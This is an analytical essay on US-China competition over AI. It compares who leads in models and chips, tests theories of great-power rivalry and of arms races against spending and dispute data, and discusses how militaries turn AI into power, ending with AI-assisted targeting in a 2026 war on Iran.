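# Theories of Great-Power Rivalry over AI and the Role of Military Competition

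## What the competition is about and what theories of rivalry claim

The United States and China are competing to build, own and use the most capable artificial intelligence (AI). Both are great powers, meaning states strong enough to shape the security of all the others, and both governments include AI in their plans for economic growth and national security. Scholars and officials explain the competition with theories of international relations that are mostly decades older than the technology. Those theories come from the study of armies, nuclear weapons, trade and earlier industrial revolutions, and they may not fit AI.

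### Who competes, and over what

Governments fund, regulate and restrict AI development, but companies build the models. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American companies as real competitors at the frontier, meaning the most capable models at a given time: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. China has dozens of developers. DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a hedge fund, and Z.ai out of Tsinghua University. Meituan, a food-delivery company, released a strong model in June 2026, trained without hardware from Nvidia, the American chip designer. Gul thinks having many developers helps China, since the country would stay at the frontier even if one or two of them failed. The American companies mostly keep their models private, while many Chinese developers publish the weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, so anyone can download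 and run it.

Other states matter because they control part of the supply chain or have a good AI laboratory. Taiwan manufactures most of the world's advanced chips. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced of these chips. Britain hosts much of Google DeepMind, and France has Mistral AI. None of these countries could match the two rivals on its own, though some could slow them down.

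The rivals compete first for chips, because training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialized processors. Chan and Castillo (2026), in *As the world debates the risks of AI*, report that US-led restrictions have cut China off from some of the best chips and from the machines that make them. Chips need data centers and electricity to provide computing power, or compute, and producing a model takes compute, data and skilled people. Armies and businesses then have to use the model. The rivals also compete, less visibly, to write the technical standards that everyone else's products will follow, and both governments mention this contest.

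A country can lead in one area of AI competition and trail in another. According to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026), which summarizes Stanford University's AI Index, the United States led in models (50 to China's 30) and private investment ($285.9 billion), while China led in robots and research publications (41 percent of top papers).

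### Who is ahead in December 2026

The United States leads China in AI models by roughly half a year. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index, found that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, got a similar answer using a method borrowed from school exams. It gave each model an ability score θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumed that the chance of success depends only on the difference between them, p = σ(θ − δ), where σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. CAISI fitted this formula to results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks and estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the strongest Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind the American frontier.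 The tests DeepSeek itself chose had suggested a gap of about two months. CAISI's estimate calls for some caution because the agency belongs to one of the two rival countries, but it fixed its list of tests in advance and included some that no developer could have trained on.

The gap looks smaller when expressed as a percentage. The Stanford index put the difference between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published in the state-owned China Daily, reported in October that it was around 3 percent, the lowest on record. These figures are consistent with a lag of several months, because scores bunch together on tests that every strong model has nearly mastered and spread out on harder ones, as CAISI's results show. On one mathematics contest, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100. On a private test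 of rewriting software tools in another programming language, the scores were 44 and 78.

Newer Chinese models have stayed a few months behind the leading closed models, at least in hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks how far models with published weights trail closed ones on cyberattack tasks. In July 2026 it estimated a gap of four to seven months, down from a range of six to ten months through most of 2025. In December AISI reported in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the gap had broadly held, with an October model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI performing about as well as an Anthropic model from June. Baker (2026), in *Where Does China Stand in the AI Competition?*, puts the general lag at around six months and adds that Chinese models often cost less than a tenth as much to use. The broadcaster DW describes the Chinese strategy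 as one of "good enough" open models, which Chinese firms adopted because they could not get the best chips.

Military use of AI has no public ranking of this kind. American officials claim that the United States leads in it, but outsiders have little evidence to check the claim against.

Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University told Chan and Castillo that the half-year gap is "narrow and fragile." The law professors Arbel and Tokson go further in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), arguing that any such lead is temporary because knowledge about AI leaks to competitors. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024 and kept quiet about its methods. But the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later.

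A lead of months would matter far more if AI systems began to improve themselves. The first country with such systems might turn a small lead into a decisive strategic advantage, one large enough to dominate all rivals. Arbel and Tokson accept that self-improvement could produce a durable lead, but they doubt it would, because returns to investment in AI have tended to diminish and because hardware and electricity would soon become the bottleneck. Much of the dispute over racing is about whether self-improvement would produce such a lead, and people who agree about every benchmark can still disagree about this.

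### What Washington and Beijing say they want

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) sets out the official American case for racing. It opens with President Trump's call for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance." The argument in the introduction, which the Washington think tank CNAS annotated in its own *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), is that whoever has the largest "AI ecosystem" will set the world's standards for AI and reap broad economic and military benefits ("economic and security" benefits on the White House's *AI Action Plan* web page). The United States and its allies must therefore win, as America won the space race. The resulting policy has three parts: removing barriers to innovation, building data centers and other infrastructure, and leading in international diplomacy and security.

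Much of the case's force comes from fear of losing. Arbel and Tokson, who oppose it, quote Vice President JD Vance's worry that if America paused for safety, Americans might find themselves "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.," meaning AI under the influence of the People's Republic of China. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, warned that a country that falls behind on AI will fall behind in everything, including science, education and arms. If that is right, no later policy could easily repair the loss from coming second to an authoritarian rival, and even a modest chance of that loss would justify a good deal of haste. The argument is weakest where it moves from size to standards and from standards to benefits. If the runner-up also gets most of the benefits, a lead is still worth having, but worth much less than "dominance" suggests.

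Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth turned the idea of a race into orders in the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department now calls itself. In this memorandum, signed on January 9, he wrote that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future, "and therefore speed wins." He used the same phrase in a speech at the rocket company SpaceX, according to *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, published by the Air Force's Air University. He also wrote in the memorandum that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." Alignment is the degree to which an AI system does what people intend. Hegseth gave no estimate of either risk.

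The orders require the newest commercial models to reach the armed forces within 30 days of public release. A board that meets monthly may waive any requirement not written into law. Contracts for AI services must permit "any lawful use," and officials are to weigh risks as if the country were at war. Seven projects lead the effort, including Swarm Forge, which focuses on drone-age tactics, and another on AI agents that help plan and run battles.

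Hegseth and the Action Plan describe different races. The Action Plan is about having the biggest AI industry, whereas Hegseth wants the military to adopt what that industry has already made, faster than an enemy can adapt. He wrote of an "AI arms race," a label many scholars reject, but the memorandum's public text refers only to "adversaries" and "the enemy" and never uses the word "China."

China's stated aims sound less like a race. In August 2025 the State Council (2025), the country's cabinet, issued its opinions on the "AI+" initiative, a plan to spread AI through science, industry, consumption, daily life, government and international cooperation. Its dated targets concern how widely AI is used. Smart devices and AI agents are to reach penetration above 70 percent by 2027 and above 90 percent by 2030, and China is to have fully entered an "intelligent economy and smart society" by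 2035. The means overlap with those on the American list and include breakthroughs in AI chips, very large computing clusters, talent and technical standards. The cabinet also promises to support open-source models, help poorer countries, and treat AI as an "international public good" governed mainly through the United Nations.

This does not prove that China is staying out of the competition. The same document calls for a greater ability to use AI in "maintaining and shaping national security," and an earlier State Council plan, from 2017, set the goal of making China the world's leading center of AI innovation by 2030. A civilian economic plan is also a poor guide to military intentions. Still, the difference in emphasis is real. Gul also sees American companies making moonshot attempts at artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most cognitive work, while China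 focuses more on practical applications and spreading them through its economy.

### The main theories of rivalry

Most theories of great-power rivalry begin with anarchy. In international relations, the word means that no authority stands above states, not that their relations are chaotic. No world police force can rescue a country from a stronger attacker, and no court can compel a great power to keep its promises. If Washington and Beijing agreed to slow down AI development, each would have to consider what it could do if the other cheated.

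Realists conclude that states must look after their own security and therefore care about their power relative to others. They disagree about how much power is enough. Offensive realists such as John Mearsheimer argue that a great power can never be certain of another's intentions and so takes as much power as it safely can, which would include seeking a lead in AI. Defensive realists, who build on the work of Kenneth Waltz, argue that states mainly want to be safe and that reaching for dominance tends to unite others against them. They worry most about the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make another less safe, so that both end up worse off.

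Liberal institutionalists, of whom Robert Keohane is the best known, accept that anarchy exists but think states can do a lot to limit its effects. Agreements and international bodies let governments check on each other, punish cheating and build reputations, so cooperation can benefit even rivals who dislike each other. For AI, this view draws attention to measures such as inspection, incident reports and shared safety standards.

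Constructivists hold that whether states see each other as enemies depends on more than material power. Alexander Wendt's standard example is that 500 British nuclear weapons worry Americans less than five North Korean ones. On this view, the US-China rivalry over AI depends partly on how the two countries think and talk about each other, and calling it a race may encourage them to race.

Economic theories of leadership attribute the rise and fall of great powers to industrial change. In one version, the country that first dominates a new industry pulls ahead. In Jeffrey Ding's version, a country's success depends on how widely it spreads a general-purpose technology through its economy. Such a technology, like electricity, improves many sectors but brings benefits slowly. The Action Plan's reference to the largest ecosystem is closer to the first version, and the State Council's adoption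 targets are closer to Ding's.

Research on AI and the balance of power mostly adds AI to these older concepts, especially realist ones, according to Bode's 2024 review of the field, *AI Technologies and International Relations*. Much of it assumes that security competition becomes closer to inevitable the more a state's power depends on AI. Bode also notes that this work tends to treat technology either as a neutral tool or as a force with its own logic, to which states can only adapt. Both views leave out the people who decide what to build. Some researchers, mostly scholars of military innovation, doubt that AI will give armies as large an advantage as the rest of the field supposes.

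### How to test a theory of the rivalry

A useful theory should explain why states compete over AI, what form the competition takes and how dangerous it is. It should also be clear what evidence would count against the theory. Theories of international politics fail this last requirement most often. A realist can read China's language about a public good as a cover for ambition and a blunt statement of ambition as confirmation, so neither document tests the theory.

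The theories differ in which parts of the rivalry they explain well. Offensive realism readily explains why the two states compete, but it explains much less about the form the competition takes, such as why the American effort runs through three private companies or why Chinese firms give their best work away. Economic theories explain companies and adoption well but barely address the risk of war. Constructivism can explain why Chinese capabilities alarm Washington when similar British ones do not, though predicting how fast a change in language should change behavior is harder.

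Evidence could still count against each theory. If the United States and China accepted lasting limits on their most capable models, and kept to them even when cheating would have benefited them, that would count strongly against offensive realism, which is partly why the 2026 summits are of interest. Liberal institutionalism would be weakened if the two governments built inspections and reporting channels but behaved exactly as before. A long period of friendlier talk with no change in spending or secrecy would count against constructivism. Among economic theories, Ding's would be weakened most if a country stayed a few months ahead at the frontier, adopted AI slowly, and still pulled away from its rival in wealth and power. A slower innovator that overtook the leader through wide adoption would count against the version that emphasizes dominance of a new industry.

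## Is the competition over AI an arms race?

An arms race is an abnormally fast military build-up by two or more rivals, each driven by the others' build-up. Hegseth wrote that there is an arms race in AI, but most scholars who have studied the question disagree. The distinction matters because past arms races were associated with a higher risk of war, and a competition that only resembles an arms race may not carry that risk.

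### Richardson's model

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist and Quaker, worked out the classic mathematical model between the world wars. He imagined two states with arsenals of size x and y and wrote down how fast each arsenal grows:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here k and l measure how strongly each state reacts to the other's arms. The coefficients a and b measure the burden of cost, which restrains a state more as its arsenal grows. Richardson called g and h grievances, meaning the arming each state would do even if its rival had no arms.

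Suppose a = b = 1 and g = h = 10. If neither side reacts to the other, each builds up to 10 and stops, because at that size cost cancels out grievance. With a reaction of 0.5 on both sides, growth stops when 0.5y − x + 10 = 0. The two states are identical, so x = y, and both settle at 20. Half of each arsenal exists only because of the other one. With a reaction of 0.9, both settle at 100. With a reaction of 1.2, two equal arsenals of size x each grow at a rate of 0.2x + 10. This rate is always positive and rises with x, so the arsenals grow faster and faster until something outside the model, such as bankruptcy or war, ends the race.

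In general, the race settles when the product of the cost terms, ab, exceeds the product of the reactions, kl. The first state's arsenal then levels off at (bg + kh)/(ab − kl). Grievance affects how large the arsenals get but not whether they stop growing. A state that reacts weakly can stabilize a race with one that reacts strongly. If one side's reaction is 2 and the other's is only 0.3, the product is 0.6, which is below 1, and the arsenals settle at 75 and 32.5.

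Richardson's model leaves out foresight, bargaining and changes of mind, and it describes each arsenal with a single number. There is no agreed number for AI, where x could be chips, spending, drones or the quality of the best AI model. Richardson's model does still distinguish a race from parallel modernization. States that modernize in parallel also have growing arsenals, but they build them for their own reasons, so k and l are close to zero.

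### Are the arms military?

The AI debate still uses the definition of an arms race from Wallace (1979), *Arms Races and Escalation*, which met researchers' need for a way to count arms races using budgets. Both sides' military spending must grow abnormally fast at the same time, because of their rivalry rather than domestic politics. The two states must also be roughly comparable in strength, and their foreign and defense policies must depend heavily on each other. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, and growth during arms races at more than 10 percent, sometimes as high as 20 to 25.

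In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Scharre accepted that the United States and China are arguably comparable and interdependent in this way, but denied that they were in an AI arms race, partly because AI is not a weapon. He argued that AI has less in common with a missile or a tank than with electricity or the internal combustion engine, and he expected its largest long-run advantages to come from civilian uses. CEPA, a Washington think tank, similarly argues that AI companies are driven by profit, that the leading ones are not building weapons, and that revenue and market share are the most reliable measures of their success. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), scholars tend to agree with Scharre that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, and for the same reason, but also that it could include an arms race in military applications.

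That argument has weakened a little since 2021. Under Hegseth's 30-day rule, the military can soon use a model that a company trained for office work to help plan battles. Chatham House (2026), the London think tank, lists the boom in defense and dual-use technology and the blurring of civil and military boundaries among the trends pushing toward a more "securitized" race, in which governments treat AI as a matter of security. Still, steel was also dual-use, and British and German steelworks supplied the naval race before 1914, but historians measure that race by counting battleships. By the same logic, an AI arms race would show up in spending on military AI.

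### Is the growth abnormal?

Scharre's main argument was that the Pentagon spent far too little on AI for an arms race. He cited an outside estimate of $5 billion for AI-related research and development in fiscal 2020, or roughly 0.7 percent of a budget of over $700 billion. But Wallace's test concerns how fast spending grows, which one year's share of the budget doesn't show. Spending on a small item can grow very quickly for years and still be a small part of the total.

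Spending on military AI did grow quickly. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. That is an increase of about 31 percent a year. The request is evidently a narrower count than the $5 billion.

The request for fiscal 2027 was much larger. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) reported in April that the Pentagon wanted $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Working Group (DAWG), a little-known office that tests drones and other autonomous systems. That was about 240 times the $225.9 million DAWG had in fiscal 2026. The whole request came to $1.5 trillion, 42 percent more than the year before. If Congress had agreed, American spending would have easily passed Wallace's growth test.

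Congress has not agreed. The request depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by simple majority, for $350 billion (DefenseScoop, 2026), including most of DAWG's money (Breaking Defense, 2026). In June, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, proposed giving up some expensive traditional weapons for cheap autonomous ones if the plan failed (Freedberg, 2026, *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*). On November 23, Senator Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the defense appropriations subcommittee, said he thought Congress was out of time for reconciliation and expected a final total closer to $1 trillion (Beinart, 2026, *Coons: Congress ‘Out Of Time’ To Do Reconciliation*).

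The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* lists $6.2 billion for drones and defenses against them, including $3 billion in added funding for DAWG. That $3 billion alone is 13 times what DAWG had the year before. But the $6.2 billion is about 0.6 percent of the bill, close to the share that Scharre dismissed in 2021. The two figures count different things, though, and other programs also contain AI.

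Software has done no better than drones. In *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, Lackey (2026) complained that the White House issued two sweeping AI directives in June, then sent Congress an $87.6 billion emergency request with no dedicated money for the software the directives called for. The nearest item was $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy." Lackey's company, Onebrief, sells AI planning software to the military, so he has an interest in the complaint, but the missing budget line is easy to check.

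Total American defense spending is not clearly growing at an abnormal rate either. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* calls its recommendation the largest annual discretionary sum for defense in American history, after inflation, but puts it at 3.22 percent of GDP, well below the Cold War average. If $1.5 trillion was a 42 percent increase, the fiscal 2026 budget was about $1.06 trillion, including that year's one-off reconciliation money. A total near $1 trillion would then mean no growth.

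China publishes no budget for military AI, so half of the test has no data. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times more than the United States on AI, but he was pushing for a larger Pentagon AI budget at the time and his company won Pentagon contracts. China's official defense budget grew by 7.2 percent in each of 2023, 2024 and 2025. That rate is above Wallace's normal range but below his threshold for a race. Many outside analysts think the official figure omits a good deal of spending.

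### Does each side react to the other?

China's clearest reaction has been in chips. China had set out in 2014 to lead the semiconductor industry by 2030, but Kyle Chan (2026) of the Brookings Institution told a House committee in April that the real acceleration began with American restrictions. The first Trump administration cut the telecoms company Huawei off from Taiwan's chip factories and kept ASML's best chipmaking machines out of China, and the Biden administration restricted advanced AI chips in 2022 and 2023. Nvidia held at least 90 percent of the Chinese market for AI chips before 2023, but by 2025 Chinese chips made up 41 percent.

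This is a strong reaction, but it differs somewhat from the one in Richardson's equations, where states respond to the size of a rival's arsenal. Chinese planners were responding to an attempt to deny them supplies, and they might have built the same factories even if the American stock of AI chips had never grown.

China shows much less sign of reacting to the American pursuit of AGI. Chan testified that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI and that Chinese industry is running several other races. One is for efficiency, and Chinese developers favor designs that save computing power by running only part of a model at a time. Another is for adoption, which the free open models encourage. The third is for robots and other physical uses of AI. Unitree, a Chinese robot maker, said it built more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and robotics is a main target of a new $138 billion national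 venture fund. Chinese companies also spend far less than American ones. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) likewise concludes that China is not obviously talking or behaving, "at any rate in public," as if it wants to beat the United States to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. The caveat about public behavior is important, and Chan himself attributes China's choices partly to policy and partly to a shortage of chips and capital. A country that does not want to race to AGI would look much the same from outside as one that lacks the means to, and DeepSeek and Alibaba do talk about reaching AGI. A large increase in China's chip supply would be a good test. If Chinese companies spent the new computing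 power on much larger training runs, Chan's account of their priorities would look doubtful.

China has not clearly won the race to adopt AI either, which is the race it is supposed to prefer. Surveys comparing AI adoption in the United States and China contradict each other, according to *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS.

American politicians say they are reacting to China, but the drone budget appears to have other causes too. Jules Hurst, the Pentagon's acting comptroller, justified it by saying that drones are changing warfare. The Senate committee named China first among the adversaries it had in mind, but it also named Russia, Iran and North Korea and cited lessons from America's own operations in 2026. If the United States reacts strongly to China while China mostly follows its own plan, Richardson's model predicts expensive arsenals that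 eventually stop growing. That prediction would fail if Chinese commanders began to match American autonomous weapons one for one, and nobody outside China has the figures to tell whether this is happening.

### An innovation race

In *(K)ein „AI Arms Race“?*, the German scholars Diehl and Lambach (2022) concluded that the competition was evident but was not a classic arms race. They then joined Stefka Schmid and Christian Reuter in a larger study. Schmid, Diehl and Reuter (2025) summarize it in *Das gefährliche Bild des „KI-Wettrüstens“* and call the competition a "geopolitical innovation race," in which rivals seek technological supremacy but still cooperate through networks of companies, governments and research institutes.

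*Arms Race or Innovation Race?* analyzes 34 strategy papers from China, the United States and the European Union for who gains, who acts, what the actors want and what they take AI to be. In a pure arms race, one side's gain is the other's loss. The strategy papers are inconsistent on this point, with the EU most open to shared gains and the United States most concerned with leadership. States in an arms race also act as single units, whereas the American papers praise a free-market ecosystem and the Chinese ones describe ministries, provinces and leading companies working together. Security appears in the papers alongside growth and national status. The papers mostly present AI as a key technology for the whole economy and only occasionally as a weapon, as in a Chinese document that mentions "killer bees." Cooperation across borders is possible but rare in practice, according to a notice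 from PEASEC, the research group behind the study.

The study describes what was written for the public by governments, which have good reasons to present their plans as peaceful and prosperous. General AI strategies will also mention the economy more than a defense ministry's war plans would. A bigger problem is that the policy papers Schmid and colleagues cite date from 2017 to 2021, before ChatGPT, the 2022 chip controls and Hegseth's memorandum. They themselves note that the American government and industry have moved closer together since 2025. Their category probably still fits the competition as a whole better than "arms race" does, but the evidence for it comes from a calmer period.

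### The case for the name

Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) argue in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* that the dynamics of an arms race are already observable. The war in Ukraine has cut the time needed to develop AI-enabled weapons from years to months. China, Russia, Iran and North Korea now trade battlefield lessons and develop systems together, and China supplies an estimated 80 percent of the critical electronics in Russian drones. Several states are spending more on autonomous systems. If leaders come to believe that large numbers of cheap autonomous weapons win wars, each will want to out-produce the others, as usually happens in an arms race.

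Defenders of the term "arms race" can also question the budget test, which suits battleships better than software. Private investors pay most of the cost of a frontier model, and an army can then adopt it for comparatively little. A military build-up in AI could therefore be fast and reciprocal while adding little to the defense budget. Scharre thought that counting private money would only weaken the case, since most of it has nothing to do with weapons. That was a fair reply when armies made little use of commercial models, but it is less convincing now that the Pentagon wants each new model within a month of its release.

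Scharre allowed that there could be an arms race in the biological sense, in which predator and prey evolve to keep up with each other. Two armies could each automate more decisions to match the other's speed, and end up with less control over their weapons and no advantage. He thought "security dilemma" was a better term for this risk.

The term "arms race" fits autonomous weapons best. The Pentagon sought abnormal growth in its 2027 request, and even the Senate's much smaller figure is a sharp increase for one office. Calling this part of the competition an arms race would still require evidence that China is building at a similar pace and in response to the American build-up. Kempkey and colleagues, who take Scharre's objections seriously, also leave open whether the competition is a real arms race or ordinary modernization.

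### Do arms races lead to war?

Political scientists have tested whether arms races lead to war by counting disputes between states and checking how many became wars. Wallace fitted a curve to each great power's arms spending to estimate how fast it was growing before a dispute. He then multiplied the two sides' growth rates and counted a high product as an arms race. He found a strong link between arms races and war, but later researchers found a much weaker one.

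| Study | Disputes | Became war after an arms race | Became war without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace, 1979 | 99, major powers | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Paul Diehl, 1983 | 86, major powers | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Susan Sample, 1997 | 257, major powers | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |
| Recount with newer data | 2,324, strategic rivals | 20 of 95 (21%) | 180 of 2,229 (8%) |

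Paul Diehl (not the Carlo Diehl of the innovation-race study) found two large problems in Wallace's work. Multiplying growth rates can make a one-sided build-up look like a race, because 30 percent growth on one side and 3 percent on the other give almost the same product as 9.5 percent on both. Wallace had also split the world wars into many pairs of states, so two wars supplied much of his evidence. After Diehl recoded the data, the remaining difference was small enough to arise by chance about three times in ten.

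Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, tried to settle the matter by combining different measures of arms races with different lists of disputes. The link between arms races and escalation was positive and statistically significant in every combination, and removing the controversial pairs from the world wars did not change the findings much. In the version shown in the table, chance alone would produce a difference that large about three times in 10,000.

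All these studies began with disputes, so they could not detect an arms race that deterred one. Douglas Gibler, Toby Rider and Marc Hutchison dealt with this in 2005 by listing arms races between strategic rivals from 1816 to 1993, whether or not a dispute followed. They found that arms races made both disputes and wars more likely. The recount in the table uses their approach to arms races but, like the earlier studies, looks only at confrontations that happened. It counts a confrontation as a war if at least 1,000 people died.

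None of this establishes that arms races cause wars. *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate* (Crescenzi and Diehl, 1998) argued, in reply to Sample, that the link might be direct, indirect or spurious, and that researchers needed a better theory to tell which. Two states that claim the same territory, for example, have reason to arm and reason to fight, even if arming does not itself lead to war. Causation can also run the other way, because a government that already expects a war will arm for it. Controlling for rivalry helps, but rivalries differ in intensity, and the most intense probably produce both more weapons and more wars. The opposite theory, that arming keeps the peace, has less support, since disputes after an arms race did not end in war less often than other disputes in any of the four samples.

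Kempkey and colleagues point out that arms races have been most dangerous between existing rivals, and the United States and China are already rivals. Even so, in the recount, about four in five confrontations that followed a build-up did not become wars. The studies also measured military spending and troop numbers, often in periods before nuclear weapons, and no one has yet tested whether competition in software is linked to war in the same way.

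## How AI becomes military power

Budgets and drone counts are a poor guide to how well a military fights. A better AI model adds no military power until armed forces turn it into something they can use. The two main theories of how they do this make different predictions about which countries will gain most.

### From a model to an advantage

To use AI, a military first needs suitable training data. General models learn mostly from public text and images, but an army wants models for tasks such as recognizing enemy vehicles from the air. In *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, the technology investor and policy analyst Charles Ferguson (2026) argues that China is badly short of military training data because it has not fought a war since 1979. He thinks Ukraine has the best data.

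Engineers then have to connect the model to military networks, which can be quick. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report, cites a Pentagon official who said the department had integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release. Even then, staff may not be able to make full use of the model. Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) quotes another official as saying that 20 minutes at home with Anthropic's model, Claude, achieved as much as four hours on government systems. The military's own platform, GenAI.mil, did not let the official build agents or use AI inside an email inbox. The twelvefold difference is one person's estimate, but it suggests that the limits of military systems can greatly reduce how much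 staff get done with AI.

Officers also need doctrine, an agreed way of fighting with the new tool, and their people need practice with it. One official quoted by Vincent refuses to see any staff work that has not been through AI at least once, partly to force people to learn. Commanders also need to trust a system about the right amount, because those who distrust it leave it switched off and those who trust it too much stop checking its answers. If AI is going to guide weapons, factories have to build those weapons in large numbers.

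### Adoption-capacity theory

The political scientist Michael Horowitz developed adoption-capacity theory to explain who gains from a military innovation. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz 2018) applies the theory to AI. According to the theory, adopting an innovation requires money and organizational change. The amount of money depends on the cost of each unit and on whether commercial companies already make the underlying technology. The organizational change is hard if the innovation disrupts what a military sees as its main task or threatens the standing of the officers in charge.

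An expensive innovation favors countries that are already rich and strong if militaries can adopt it without reorganizing. A cheap one that requires major reorganization can favor newcomers, because leading militaries are often the most attached to what made them leaders. Britain invented the aircraft carrier in 1918, but the Royal Navy was the best in the world at fighting with battleships and wanted carriers mainly to launch spotter planes for them. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and used the carrier as a floating airfield. Similarly, all of Europe had railroads, rifles and the telegraph in the mid-nineteenth century, but Prussia was the first to combine them to move armies quickly.

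How hard it is to catch up in military AI depends on where the useful technology comes from. If militaries can adapt civilian AI, Horowitz expects it to spread quickly and any lead to be short. Militaries with systems of similar quality would then compete on quantity. If the most valuable uses have no civilian equivalent, such as software that manages a battle at machine speed, he expects rivals to find them harder to copy and early adopters to keep their advantage longer.

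In *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power* (2018), Horowitz leans toward the first outcome and expects moving first to bring only limited advantages in most areas. He considered only systems built for single tasks, but the free Chinese models released since then support his view, at least for the models themselves. In *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (2026), Elbaum adds that adversaries can copy the abilities of the public American models that military systems are built on, without breaching the Pentagon's own systems.

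### The example of electricity

In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) expect AI to change armies slowly and broadly, as electricity did. General-purpose technologies depend on other inventions to produce large gains. Replacing a factory's steam engine with an electric motor saved little energy. The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and reorganized the factory accordingly. Ding and Dafoe think armies follow a similar path, in which the technology takes decades to improve many military tasks a little and to raise what industry can produce in wartime.

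Electricity gave armies and navies searchlights, telegraphs, radio and guns that could be fired together from one control point, not the army-destroying rays that forecasters in the late nineteenth century expected. Even Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer who led the effort to electrify the fleet, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever." The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about 15 years to integrate it, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority aboard ship. Radar, among the most important military uses of electricity, did not arrive until the 1940s. Electricity also mattered in factories. Britain had 154 military airplanes when the First World War began and was building 30,000 a year by the end.

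Horowitz thinks civilian technology tends to even out military power between countries. Ding and Dafoe argue instead that militaries with a strong civilian industry behind them gain the most, since electrifying an army takes more than one generator. Before 1914 the Russian military worked hard to adopt electricity, sponsoring research, training scientists and developing excellent electric mines. But Russia had no leading electrical companies of its own, and the war cut off imports. At Tannenberg in 1914, where the Germans captured 100,000 men, Russian forces had few telephones and little idea how to encrypt radio messages, so the Germans could read their marching orders.

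To check whether Russia was simply behind in everything, Ding and Dafoe looked at submarines, which had few civilian uses, and found a much smaller gap between Russia and Britain. The comparison helps but is imperfect, because Russian submarines relied on German engines and suffered when war broke out. Ding and Dafoe also acknowledge that a single case is limited evidence. They suggest that AI's slow period, counted from the deep learning breakthroughs of the early 2010s, could last until around the 2050s, though they acknowledge that adoption may be getting faster in general.

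The two theories lead to different expectations. The entries for China and smaller powers in the last column follow from Ding and Dafoe's general argument and are not forecasts they made.

| | Adoption-capacity theory | Ding and Dafoe |
|---|---|---|
| United States | May repeat the Royal Navy's mistake of inventing first and reorganizing last | Keeps an advantage if its military can draw on a wide base of AI engineers |
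| China | Could shift power in Asia if it accepts AI in command sooner | Gains through its own large industry, but cannot leap ahead with one special weapon |
| Smaller powers | Follow quickly if civilian AI is good enough, and fall behind if the best uses are purely military | Can copy single applications but lag across the whole range |

### Maven and the war on Iran

In 2018 Horowitz contrasted Project Maven, which used algorithms to sort drone video, with the US Navy's plans for drones that fly from aircraft carriers. He thought Maven would be relatively easy to adopt because it threatened no high-status job. He thought carrier drones would be harder, and the Navy had passed over an armed design in favor of the MQ-25, which refuels crewed jets. Horowitz was right about both. By 2026 Maven was helping to choose targets in a major war, while the Navy's first carrier drones, as Ferguson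 notes, won approval for low-rate production only in May of that year.

The Maven Smart System, made by the American software company Palantir, combines satellite images and other intelligence. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said the Pentagon relied on the system to identify top-priority targets in Iran and to help choose the weapons. In the first hours of the war, AI helped process and rank about 1,000 strike coordinates, according to the news site East Post, although planners had probably prepared many of them long before.

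On that first day, February 28, American missiles hit a primary school in the town of Minab. A UN mission counted 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Klare puts the toll at more than 170. Most of the dead were children. The British magazine Prospect reports that the school had once been part of a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, as satellite images from 2013 show.

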